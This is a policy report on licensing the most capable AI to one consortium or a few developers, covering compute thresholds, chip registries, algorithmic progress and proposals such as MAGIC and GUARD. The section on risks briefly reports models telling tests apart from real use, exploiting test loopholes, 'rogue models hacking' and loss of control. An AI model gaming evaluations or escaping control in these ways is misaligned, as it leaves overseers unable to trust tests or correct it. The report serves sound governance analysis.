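# Licensing the most capable AI to one consortium or a few developers

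## Ways to treat the most capable AI: open, licensed or banned

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the moment, which can write software, answer research-level questions and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Governments can let anyone with enough money build such systems, require developers to get permission first, or ban the work. Some proposals come close to a ban and would allow only one international consortium, or a few companies or state laboratories, to develop the most capable AI, under strict conditions on safety, security and inspection. In this report, the top tier is development above the line that such a scheme sets, and a licensee is a body permitted to work there.

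### How developers train a frontier model

A frontier model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections whose strengths are numbers called weights. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) explains that a new network starts with random weights and can do nothing useful. In pre-training, the first and most expensive stage, developers feed it billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve it whenever it makes a mistake. In post-training, developers train the model further on chosen material and reward good answers until it performs the tasks they want. The result is a very large file of numbers. Anyone with that file and enough chips can run the model, including a thief who copies it, and a developer who publishes the weights cannot withdraw them.

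The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, says one pre-training run takes tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips working for weeks or months. The size of a run is the number of arithmetic operations in it, or FLOP. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, estimated about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI). That was the largest run Epoch AI knew of at the time.

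The H100, a widely used AI chip from Nvidia, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak, and real training runs reach perhaps 30 percent of that. At that rate, one chip would need roughly 53,000 years to complete a training run of Grok 4's size, and a hundred thousand chips would need a little over six months.

Few organisations have that many chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the computing capacity of five leading developers at the end of 2025, counted in H100 equivalents: 1.7 million for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1 million for Meta's laboratory and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI. These estimates have wide margins of error (DeepMind's figure could be anywhere from 1 to 2.5 million), and only part of the capacity goes to training, because the same chips also serve customers. OpenAI and Anthropic rent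 almost all of this hardware from cloud companies, so a regulator who wants to see where a model is being trained may have to ask the cloud company for access.

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an August 2026 article from the Center for American Progress, names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as the clear leaders. It lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI among the others working on frontier models. Joining them gets harder each year. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the compute used in frontier training runs has grown fivefold a year since 2020 and the cost about 3.5-fold, and the largest data centres take around two years to build. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia that runs on Chinese chips has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest.

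Being at the frontier also costs more than a single training run. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent roughly $5 billion on research computing in 2024, and that only about a tenth of it paid for the final training of models it released. The rest went to experiments and other research. A follower who already knows what works can skip many of the experiments, and can train its own model on the outputs of a stronger one, a technique called distillation. Denain and Wu looked for this advantage in the accounts of two smaller Chinese companies and found it plausible in one and not visible in the other. Money and hardware therefore limit the frontier to a few developers at any given time, but the capabilities those developers had last year tend to spread.

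### Licences, conditions, exclusivity and bans

A licence is permission that a developer must have before it acts. Under most regulation, a company can act without permission, and an authority penalises it later if it broke a rule. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) contrast the two approaches in *Frontier AI Regulation* and point out that aviation, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking already require permission. Firms in those industries first get approval, then report regularly to the government and follow safety rules attached to the permission, which are called licence conditions. For AI, Smith suggests requiring secure facilities and hardware, periodic tests for dangerous abilities during training, and monitoring after release. An authority can withdraw a developer's licence if it stops meeting the conditions.

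Exclusivity is the rule that only licensees may legally work on the most capable AI. Every binding licensing scheme has this rule, because without it a licence would do little more than certify good conduct. The schemes differ in how many licences the authority may issue. Some admit any capable newcomer that meets the conditions, while others have a closed list that keeps newcomers out however good their evidence.

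A ban bars every developer from top-tier work. It can be permanent or include a restart test, a stated condition under which the work may resume. The best-known call for a ban includes such a test. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks) until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Draft treaty texts such as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would write such a prohibition into international law.

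### Permission to develop and permission to release

Smith lists three points at which an authority can step in: assembling the cluster of chips, training the model, and deploying it. For example, Microsoft, which has supplied computing to OpenAI, might need a licence for its data centres, while OpenAI might need one licence to train a model there and another to offer it to customers.

A release licence is the more familiar idea because it resembles drug approval, where a company may develop a drug but not sell it before testing. Anderljung and colleagues give several reasons why it may fall short for AI. Someone can steal or leak a model's weights before release. Development and deployment also overlap, since developers use models internally and test them on small groups long before a public launch. Some models may never go on general sale and still have large effects, for instance by producing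 inventions that the company then sells. Development licences are rarer but do exist. In the United States, experimental aircraft need a special certificate before anyone may test them, and people who hold certain dangerous pathogens and toxins must register, pass security checks and accept inspections. Anderljung and colleagues would keep licensing for the highest-risk AI activities, and in 2023 they thought that requiring licences for the systems of the day could burden developers out of proportion to the risk.

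American politics in 2026 provided an example of each approach. On 2 June the president signed an order that expressly disclaimed any mandatory licensing of new models. Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, which removed them from public access. OpenAI then held back the general launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The Center for American Progress and ARI's *A Federal Framework for Governing Frontier AI* both call the result licensing in all but name. In effect it is a licence to release models, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already trained theirs when the government intervened. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would apply at an earlier stage. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) describes it as in effect a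 permit system for work on "advanced" AI, with a new federal department deciding what counts as advanced.

Reserving the most capable AI for a few organizations requires licensing its development, because a rule that covered only release would still let anyone train such a model and keep it.

### Five legal positions

The options range from letting anyone train the most capable AI to banning its training entirely. The table sorts them by who may train it and who has to prove something first.

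| Legal position | Who may train in the top tier | Who must prove what | If no one proves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open development | Anyone | No developer, in advance; an authority must show that a developer broke the general law | Training continues |
| Licences for all who qualify | Every developer that meets the conditions | Each applicant, that it meets them | That applicant may not train; those who have proved it may |
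| A few licensees | A small number of bodies on a closed list | Each listed body, that it meets the conditions; outsiders get no hearing | No listed body may train, and no outsider may take its place |
| One licensee | A single body, such as a consortium of states | That body, to those who oversee it | No one trains |
| Ban | No one | Whoever wants the ban lifted, that the restart test is met, if there is one | No one trains |

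If nobody knows whether a model is dangerous, open development lets its developer go ahead, while every other position allows the work to be stopped. The positions in the two bottom rows lead to the same outcome.

Actual proposals often combine rows of the table. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar, describes a flat ban on superintelligence and a pause on less powerful "advanced" AI until a federal regulator has clear rules and a process for reviewing models. Advanced AI would then move to some form of licensing, while superintelligence would stay banned.

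### What the schemes are for, and the worry about them

People who favour the strictest schemes worry most about loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. On evidence from before December 2025, it judged that AI systems lacked the necessary abilities but were improving in relevant ones, such as working autonomously. It also found that models were more often telling tests apart from real use and exploiting loopholes in the tests, so testers could miss a dangerous ability. In August 2026 the Center for American Progress referred to numerous recently disclosed incidents of rogue models hacking. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* reports that many people put the chance of human extinction from future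 AI at around 10 percent. Anyone who takes such a figure seriously has a reason to want control over training as well as release, because developers could lose control of a model before releasing it.

Misuse requires a person with bad intentions and a model that helps them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a competition in which an AI agent found 77 percent of the vulnerabilities in real software, a skill useful to both attackers and defenders. During 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. Fewer developers would mean fewer copies of the weights to steal and fewer companies to watch. But some misuse involves systems that no plausible licensing threshold would cover, such as a narrow drug-discovery system that researchers set to look for poisons. Anderljung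 and colleagues recount that it generated over 40,000 candidate molecules, including known chemical weapons.

The third risk is a race between states. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) observes that governments are reluctant to regulate AI when they see it as a source of national power. This reluctance may grow as the technology improves. Critics of a moratorium use game theory to argue that all states might be better off if all stopped, but each gains by carrying on. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that under certain conditions stopping is in a state's own interest. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, takes American models to be around seven months ahead of Chinese ones, so a national licence that held American developers back for a year could end their lead. This makes a joint project appealing, such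 as the proposed Multinational AGI Consortium. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work people can. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) compared an international monopoly with two alternatives, stopping the spread of the technology and verifying that states keep to agreed rules, and concluded that it was too soon to tell which was most feasible.

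The chief worry about the remedy is that it concentrates power. Developers with the only lawful right to build the most capable AI would have an advantage over every competitor, and the licensing body would have power over them. Smith warns that badly drawn rules could lock in the dominance of a handful of companies. A former chairman of a US federal commission, writing for Brookings, notes that protection from competitors is no doubt important to those who propose licensing. The Center for American Progress is more concerned with the official who decides. Without public rules, it argues, a president could give one political party early access to a new model and deny it to the other, or delay one company's release while approving that of a rival in which his family has invested. High costs already keep the number of frontier developers small, but costs change and newcomers find investors.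 A closed list would keep the number small by law, regardless of cost.

### If the conditions are strict enough

A licensing rule is a de facto ban if no one obtains or uses a licence under it, either because no developer can meet the conditions or because the authority does not act. For example, a statute might let a licensee train a top-tier model only after proving, to a very high standard, that the model cannot escape human control. If nobody knows how to prove this when the statute takes effect, no one will train such a model.

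A ban that can be lifted once a test is met is much like a licence that nobody has earned yet. Finke examines how states might relax an international limit on training compute. Finke's two main requirements for the test are that it should track the real level of risk and leave states enough freedom that they do not break the agreement. Both are also hard to achieve with a licence condition. Everyone should also be able to tell when the test has been met, which is difficult when it concerns progress in safety research.

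A licence with very strict conditions may still differ from a ban. A single developer can apply for a licence with its own evidence, and an authority has to answer. The test in the 2025 statement depends on agreement among scientists and on public support, which no single developer can supply. A licensee may also keep its staff, chips and weights together while it waits, whereas a ban might scatter them. It is unclear how much of this difference remains as the conditions tighten, and a designer has to settle that before choosing between a licence and a ban.

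## Drawing the line around the top tier

A licensing scheme has to define the restricted AI work precisely enough for a company to tell, before it starts, whether it needs a licence. Designers have used three measures: the number of operations in a training run, the abilities a model shows in tests, and the size of a cluster of chips. Most proposals combine at least two, because each measure can fail in a different way.

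### Counting training FLOP

Training FLOP is the most common measure because a developer can calculate it in advance. As a rule of thumb, training a language model takes six FLOP per active weight per token (a word or part of one). According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the larger of DeepSeek's two V4 models has 49 billion active weights and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, which by this rule took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A developer can declare the figure before training starts, and a cloud company or inspector can compare it with the number of chips used and the hours they run.

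*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed enforcing a single consortium's monopoly with a limit on training compute. It suggested that states forbid everyone else to train models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. That limit was low even then, since Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released the same year, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train.

They also suggested using two thresholds instead of one, an arrangement that the researcher David Dalrymple, known as davidad, has worked out in detail. Above the lower "Frontier" threshold, a training run may proceed only under supervision. In Dalrymple's version, government inspectors test the model for dangerous abilities as it trains and can pause the run at any time, though the developer can appeal. Above the higher "Horizon" threshold, training is illegal by default. Dalrymple would allow an exception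 if a supermajority of an expert board accepts the safety case and every participating state agrees. This exception is formally a licence, but any one state could block it indefinitely.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* also has two lines. Training above 10²⁴ FLOP is illegal unless a technical body grants an exception for something like medical technology. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the draft in effect requires a demanding licence, since a developer has to submit its code and data for review, use only techniques on an approved list, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Aguirre (2025), in the *Appendixes* to the essay *Keep the Future Human*, would set both lines a thousand times higher, with registration from 10²⁵ FLOP and a prohibition above 10²⁷.

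Any such number needs counting rules. Chips do more operations a second on shorter, less precise numbers, so the draft agreement converts all operation counts to a standard 16-bit equivalent, or uses the raw total if that is higher. Distillation is harder to count because a developer could declare only the small model's training run and leave out that of the larger model it learned from. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 percent of the training compute, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Aguirre would add the teacher's compute to the student's total. Dalrymple would count every computation since September 2021 that fed into the model, including those of models that wrote some of its training data. Dalrymple's rule closes an easy loophole, but developers would have to trace where their data came from,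 and AI may have written much of the recent text on the web.

### Which models fall above each line

Two more FLOP thresholds come from rules that put duties on developers without barring anyone from the field. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) describes both. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and an American executive order, since revoked, covered models above 10²⁶. The table compares some well-known models with all of these thresholds. The figures for the DeepSeek models and GLM-5 are calculated with the rule of thumb above and exclude post-training. Those for GLM-5 use numbers reported in Recode China AI's *DeepSeek Didn't Show Up*.

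| Model | Estimated training FLOP | Public weights | Above 10²⁴ | Above 10²⁵ | Above 10²⁶ | Above 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 5 × 10²⁶ | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| GLM-5 (Z.ai) | 6.8 × 10²⁴ | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
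| gpt-oss-120B (OpenAI) | 5 × 10²⁴ | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |

The figure for Claude Opus 4 is speculative because developers of closed models often publish too little for anyone to calculate training compute. In such cases, Epoch AI usually infers it from test scores. When Epoch tried this on models whose compute it knew, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. A regulator could not prosecute anyone on such estimates and would need the developer's own records.

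The lower the line, the more existing business the scheme outlaws. By the 2025 agreement drafters' count, between 50 and 100 models were above 10²⁴ FLOP in mid-2025, so a line there would forbid outsiders from doing what many companies have already done. No known model has reached 10²⁷ FLOP, but even a high line will cover more models over time. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

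### Testing what a model can do

The danger lies in what a model can do, so a line based on capability seems better, and the 2025 agreement states a preference for one. It uses FLOP instead because no one can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. A capability test happens during or after training, when the weights that the scheme was meant to prevent may already exist.

The EU's law uses both measures. The Commission can classify a model as a systemic risk based on its tested capabilities, whatever its size, and officials can use the 10²⁵ presumption to decide which models to examine first. Aguirre sorts models by whether they are strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence, where strong intelligence means matching human experts. A developer would register a model that is strong in two of these, and would need advance approval of its safety and security plan for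 one that is strong in all three. But a system counts as autonomous if someone can "easily" make it carry out long tasks without supervision, which depends partly on what users later build around the model, and the tester has to guess that. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also found that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a low score is weak evidence that a model belongs below the line.

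Hausenloy and colleagues run into the same difficulty. They would give the consortium a monopoly on research beyond a defined level of capability, but enforce it with a FLOP limit. Capability tests seem more useful for deciding when to stop a training run that is already supervised, as in Dalrymple's scheme, than for setting a limit on outsiders.

### Counting chips

A threshold based on cluster size applies before training starts. The owner declares the chips, the state registers them, and inspectors count them. Under the draft agreement, any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals own that many. Chips count as one cluster if they share a site, are linked at more than 25 gigabits a second, or work together on the same task.

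Other proposals set this line much higher. Aguirre would require extra checks at 10¹⁸ operations a second, or roughly 1,000 H100s at full speed, and the revoked American order applied at 10²⁰, or roughly 100,000. The draft's line is so low because its drafters want illegal training on unregistered chips to be impractically slow. Sixteen H100s at full speed need about a week to perform 10²² operations and about two years to perform 10²⁴. Real training runs reach about 30 percent of peak speed, which would stretch the two years to about seven. Epoch AI puts the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's data centre in Memphis, at 1.5 million H100 equivalents. At the same 30 percent, it would pass 10²⁴ operations in under 40 minutes. Inspectors can learn very little from registration about whether the owner of a site like that is breaking the rules, so they also have to know what the chips are doing.

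A cluster line also covers a lot of harmless work, because the draft's definition includes every supercomputer, whatever its purpose. And chips are getting cheaper. Epoch AI finds that performance per dollar has risen 49 percent a year since 2023. At that rate, the $500,000 that bought 16 H100s would buy the equivalent of about 35 two years later.

Someone could also train one large model across many small clusters, each below the size limit. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) considers having states cap the memory of unregistered clusters or lower the size limit further, and having internet providers look for the traffic that distributed training produces. Barnett thinks a competent adversary might be able to disguise the traffic, and a lower size limit would mean more intrusive inspection of more people.

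### How long a fixed line lasts

Better algorithms and better data keep reducing the FLOP that a given ability requires. Suppose an ability takes C FLOP today, the line is at T, and the requirement falls g-fold each year. After t years the ability takes C/gᵗ. It reaches the line when C/gᵗ = T, which gives

t = ln(C/T) / ln(g)

If the ability takes 10²⁶ FLOP today and the line is at 10²⁴, the compute required must fall by a factor of C/T = 100 before outsiders can train a model with that ability below the line. That takes about 4.2 years if the requirement falls threefold each year (g = 3) and 2 years if it falls tenfold (g = 10).

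Estimates of g vary widely. The draft agreement uses an older figure of 3. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts scores from many tests on a common scale, estimates about 6, or 9 for only the most compute-efficient models. In February 2026 Epoch AI's Anson Ho, who has produced several of the published estimates, gave a best guess of 10 including post-training, with an 80 percent chance that the true value is between 2 and 50. The highest estimate, 60, comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the group behind the draft agreement. It measures how quickly the compute needed to match a given level of ability falls once some model has reached it. In August 2026 Barnett, who also works at MIRI, still gave the range as 3 to 60.

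| g | Basis | Years until an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP takes 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Older estimate, used in the draft agreement | 4.2 |
| 6 | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, central estimate | 2.6 |
| 10 | Epoch AI, best guess in 2026 | 2.0 |
| 60 | MIRI, catching up with existing models | 1.1 |

An outsider under a licensing scheme would be catching up with the licensee, which is what MIRI's figure measures. But such fits tend to rely on a handful of models, and some of the cheap models that caught up may have learned from the outputs of stronger ones. Outsiders couldn't do that if the licensee kept its models to itself. Ten seems a reasonable planning figure, though the true number could easily be several times larger or smaller.

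The falling price of running a model is a different quantity and does not belong in the formula. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given test score falls five- to tenfold a year, and Epoch AI puts the fall at 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. Those figures include the effects of cheaper chips and competition between sellers, and *The Price of Progress* attributes only about a threefold yearly fall to better algorithms.

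A line might erode more slowly than the formula suggests. The formula assumes that an improvement saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, but *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that some improvements save proportionally more at larger scales. The advantage of the Transformer, the standard design for language models, over the older LSTM grew from 6.3-fold at 10¹⁵ FLOP to 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶. The paper attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to the move to Transformers and a later rebalancing of model size against data, both of which help more in larger runs. Developers stuck below a cap would miss gains that only appear above it. However, the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, a millionth of the proposed line, so they are weak evidence about runs near it.

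Research by the licensee could also speed up the erosion. Hausenloy and colleagues warn that if their consortium published ways to get the same ability from smaller models, others could apply those methods to their own largest models. They propose vetting the consortium's research before sharing it. The draft agreement goes further and restricts such research everywhere. Barnett thinks governments would need some limits on research to hold AI progress back for more than a few months.

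### Gains from computation after pre-training

Developers now get much of their progress from work done after pre-training. Some of this is post-training, which changes the model's weights and so counts as training if the law defines that term broadly. Developers also let finished models reason for longer before answering, which does not change the weights and so falls outside any threshold based on training.

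Both methods weaken the link between the size of a training run and what the model can do. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that reasoning models were as big an improvement as the Transformer architecture on some tests. It also notes that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because the company focused on post-training a smaller model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI pre-trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet assessors did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals. A threshold based on training FLOP would have ranked these models in the wrong order.

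The draft agreement defines a training run to include post-training, which deals with the first method. For the second, Aguirre adds a limit of 10²⁰ operations a second on how fast anyone may run a model. Barnett suggests that inspections of large clusters may already partly solve this problem, since a model that becomes dangerous only when it reasons on a very large scale would need such a cluster. The EU's threshold refers to the cumulative compute used for training, and Caputo doubts that this wording covers reasoning except on a very strained reading.

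### Lowering the line or raising it

Outsiders' models keep improving even if the line stays fixed. If g is ten, their best legal model improves each year as if they had ten times the compute. To keep the same abilities out of reach, the authority has to lower the line by a factor of g every year, as Hausenloy and colleagues recommend in principle. Starting from 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenfold yearly cut would bring it to 10²² after two years, which 16 H100s can reach in about a week. The authority would then have to inspect universities and small firms, and eventually owners of ordinary computers.

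Dalrymple would instead raise both thresholds slightly every day on a published schedule, to avoid the jump in capabilities that might follow if a pause ended all at once. A neutral board of experts could vote to cut the thresholds quickly after a discovery that made training more efficient. Raising the thresholds keeps the number of supervised developers manageable, but it lets developers below them benefit from both better algorithms and larger training runs. The plan makes sense for someone who expects safety research to keep pace, but it is hard to defend for anyone who thinks the present thresholds are already risky.

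The power to move the line matters as much as where it starts. Under the draft agreement, the head of the technical body could change the thresholds immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless a council approved it, and the United States and China each have a veto on that council. If efficiency improves and the two countries disagree on a new threshold, the old one stays in force even though systems below it can now have the abilities it was meant to contain.

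### Models already above the line

Some models will be above any plausible line on the day it takes effect, and the weights of many are already public. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been about four months behind the best closed ones. Since nobody can withdraw published weights, the draft agreement lets people keep running existing models but forbids training them further with more than 10²³ FLOP. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, that is about one percent of its pre-training compute.

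This works only while existing models are safe enough to leave in circulation. Barnett argues that once a catastrophically dangerous model exists, restraint becomes far harder even if its developer never releases it. A few chips are enough to run a model that took tens of thousands of chips to train, and the weights of the largest open models fit into about a terabyte. A government that ordered a company to delete its copy could not prove to a rival state that none was left. The authority would have to monitor both the training and the running of models, down to very small clusters. A scheme that starts late may therefore need a different kind of line from one that starts now.

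### Showing that others stay below the line

Cloud companies are the easiest place to check. Hausenloy and colleagues note that these companies already record the size of customers' runs for their own purposes, and propose that states require them to block any run above the limit. Chips that developers own need a register. The draft agreement would give states 120 days to list every covered cluster, with updates every 90 days and two weeks' notice before any chip moves. New chips are easier to track because a few factories make nearly all of them. Chips already sold are harder to find, especially if smugglers have moved them or they are in military sites that a state will not open to inspectors.

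How complete the register must be depends on where the line is drawn. Just over a hundred H100s running for a year at 30 percent of their peak speed perform 10²⁴ operations. An ability that takes 10²⁶ operations at today's efficiency would need more than 10,000 H100s running for a year, and a cluster that size is difficult to hide. If the number of operations needed falls tenfold each year (g = 10), about a hundred H100s would be enough for the same ability two years from now.

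## Licensing a single international consortium

A licensing scheme that sets a threshold for the most capable AI must also specify who may work above it. The most restrictive option short of a ban is to license only one organization, which several states own or oversee. American officials proposed such a monopoly for nuclear energy in 1946, and several AI proposals follow the same outline.

### The 1946 plan for nuclear energy

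*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, which advisers to the US State Department wrote in early 1946, proposed an international agency called the Atomic Development Authority. The authority itself would carry out every "intrinsically dangerous" operation, such as mining uranium and producing material for bombs. Nations and their citizens could do the safe work, such as using radioactive tracers in medicine, under licence and with little inspection.

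The advisers had considered two simpler designs. One was to outlaw atomic energy and send inspectors to enforce the ban, which according to *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* "would overwhelm the capacity and the endurance of men". They thought an agency with its own research could make use of the curiosity that no police force could suppress. The other was to give the agency a monopoly on everything atomic. The report warned that this would upset so many industrial practices that states might never agree to it, so the advisers kept the monopoly small by separating dangerous work from safe work.

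*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* explains that the authority would also have owned or leased every useful deposit of uranium and thorium in the world and searched continuously for new ones. A national uranium mine would then have been illegal whatever its purpose, so an inspector who found one would not have had to prove that anyone was planning a bomb.

The plan became American policy in 1946, although Milestone Documents' *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* recounts that Secretary of State James Byrnes and others distrusted the Soviet Union and thought it foolish to give up a military advantage. Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan to the United Nations that June, added a demand that no great power be able to veto punishment of violators, and this version became known as the Baruch Plan.

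The Baruch Plan failed largely over who would move first. The Soviet Union wanted states to outlaw nuclear weapons and destroy the existing ones before controls began, so the United States, the only country with a bomb, would have had to disarm before it could check anything inside the Soviet Union. The United States would disarm only in stages as the controls took effect, so Soviet leaders would have had to admit foreign inspectors while the Americans still had bombs. Guerreschi's *Harnessing AI Risk* traces the nuclear arms race to the Soviet refusal, and notes that states settled for weaker bodies such as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) a decade later.

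In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage suggests why a similar plan for AI might fare better. Private companies developed AI, whereas nuclear weapons began as a military project, so the people who would have to agree have different habits and interests. The supply chain is also easier to control, since a single Dutch company, ASML, makes an essential machine for producing advanced chips. North Korea, by contrast, built nuclear weapons on a comparatively tiny budget. Both differences make an AI monopoly easier to enforce, but American developers, who are ahead now as the United States was in 1946, would still have to contribute their lead to a common project before anyone could be sure that their rivals had stopped.

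### The Multinational AGI Consortium

Hausenloy and colleagues proposed the most complete design for an AI monopoly, a consortium called MAGIC. They argue that audits come too late because a system may gain dangerous abilities during training, so someone has to monitor the training and be able to abort it. They conclude that this requires one central facility and a moratorium on such work everywhere else. *Taking control* (2023), a companion proposal, calls MAGIC "the world's only artificial general intelligence project".

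States would sign a treaty that makes the consortium's license exclusive by limiting outsiders' training compute, as described in the previous section. Member states would also keep a directory of advanced chips and refuse to export the chips, their designs and the equipment for making them to any state that stayed out of the treaty or broke its rules. Narrow systems, such as those that read medical images or detect fraud, would remain legal for everyone.

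Researchers at MAGIC's facility would look for designs that are easier to interpret and have known limits, rather than simply train larger versions of today's models, because nobody understands how those models work internally well enough to say what they can't do. One candidate is a "cognitive emulation", a system that imitates human reasoning steps so that its abilities stay predictable. Another keeps a system's model of the world separate from the parts that plan and act.

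Under MAGIC's development rule, researchers begin with the largest existing models and try to build something equally capable that is provably safe. If they succeed, they expand its capabilities slowly. If they cannot prove that a model is safe, they stop building until they have new evidence or a breakthrough.

This rule, more than any other part of the proposal, determines whether MAGIC would develop more capable AI or only do research under what amounts to a ban. Hausenloy and colleagues do not define the proof or say who would judge it. *Taking control* leaves the decision to world leaders and AI experts. Hausenloy and colleagues also concede that there is little evidence for the safer designs, which they describe as a theoretical possibility, and that these designs could not compete with ordinary models given more compute. If the designs fail, MAGIC never gets past the first step, and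 the world has a de facto ban on AI more capable than what existed when MAGIC opened.

The first step also gets harder the later a consortium starts. In 2023, matching existing capability meant matching GPT-4. A consortium founded now would have to prove that a far more capable system is safe before it could expand.

Meanwhile, outsiders would be catching up. GPT-4's training run used 20 times the compute limit that Hausenloy and colleagues suggested for everyone else. Outsiders could legally train a model as good as GPT-4, without having to prove anything, after about 1.3 years if the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold a year, or about 2.7 years if it falls threefold. MAGIC can wait for a proof only if its members keep lowering the limit.

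Security at the facility would resemble that of a nuclear weapons programme. The computers would not be connected to the internet, and guards and biometric locks would control entry. Scientists would work in separate compartments, undergo background checks, have their private lives monitored, and face prison for disclosing secrets. Non-compete clauses would stop them doing similar work after they left. Hausenloy and colleagues want a neutral site and mention Singapore, which has technical expertise and good relations with both Washington and Beijing.

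All member states would share the benefits. Hausenloy and colleagues expect the first benefits to be scientific, such as successors to AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. General-purpose systems would come later, if MAGIC judged them safe enough, and members would then divide the economic gains. The early benefits give states a weak reason to join, because companies outside MAGIC could also lawfully build narrow scientific systems.

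Wide membership also conflicts with secrecy. Hausenloy and colleagues would let every state join the moratorium but admit few people to the most advanced research, choosing them for expertise, security and, as far as possible, nationality. Many member states would therefore give up such research themselves and have no citizens among the people doing it. Hausenloy and colleagues leave aside whether states would accept this and what laws would enforce it. They imagine the United States and a few other countries starting with national moratoriums and later turning them into a treaty.

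### A Narrow Path and GUARD

Andrea Miotti, one of MAGIC's designers, also worked on *A Narrow Path*, which the campaign group ControlAI published in 2024. It makes an international laboratory part of a longer sequence:

- **Phase 0, Safety.** States pass laws and set up regulators to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years.
- **Phase 1, Stability.** International institutions keep those controls from collapsing under rivalry between states or secret development. GUARD, the international laboratory, belongs to this phase.
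- **Phase 2, Flourishing.** Researchers develop a science of measuring intelligence and methods for building powerful AI that stays under human control.

The plan starts with national licences for many developers. ControlAI's briefs for legislators describe a training licence for any model above 10²⁵ FLOP, a compute licence for facilities above 10¹⁷ operations a second (roughly a hundred H100s at full speed), and an application licence for putting models to use. National regulators would issue the licences and prohibit certain abilities, such as a model copying itself without permission, even for companies that meet every licence condition.

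Phase 0's prohibition on AI systems that improve other AI systems could turn the licences into something close to a ban. *A Narrow Path* limits the rule to "found systems", meaning those that result from mathematical optimisation rather than human programming, to exempt most software. In a discussion of the paper, a reader objected that this describes nearly every useful AI system of the day, including ChatGPT. Developers already use such systems to write much of their code, so a strict regulator could refuse almost any application for a training licence.

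GUARD resembles MAGIC in pooling states' research on powerful AI, and one reader described the plan as a Manhattan Project with a ban on competitors. But the 20-year prohibition on superintelligence applies to everyone, including GUARD, while MAGIC's only limit is whether it can prove safety. The same reader suggested that GUARD sell shares and subscriptions to raise money and work faster. That would give a legal monopoly a commercial reason to expand before it was ready.

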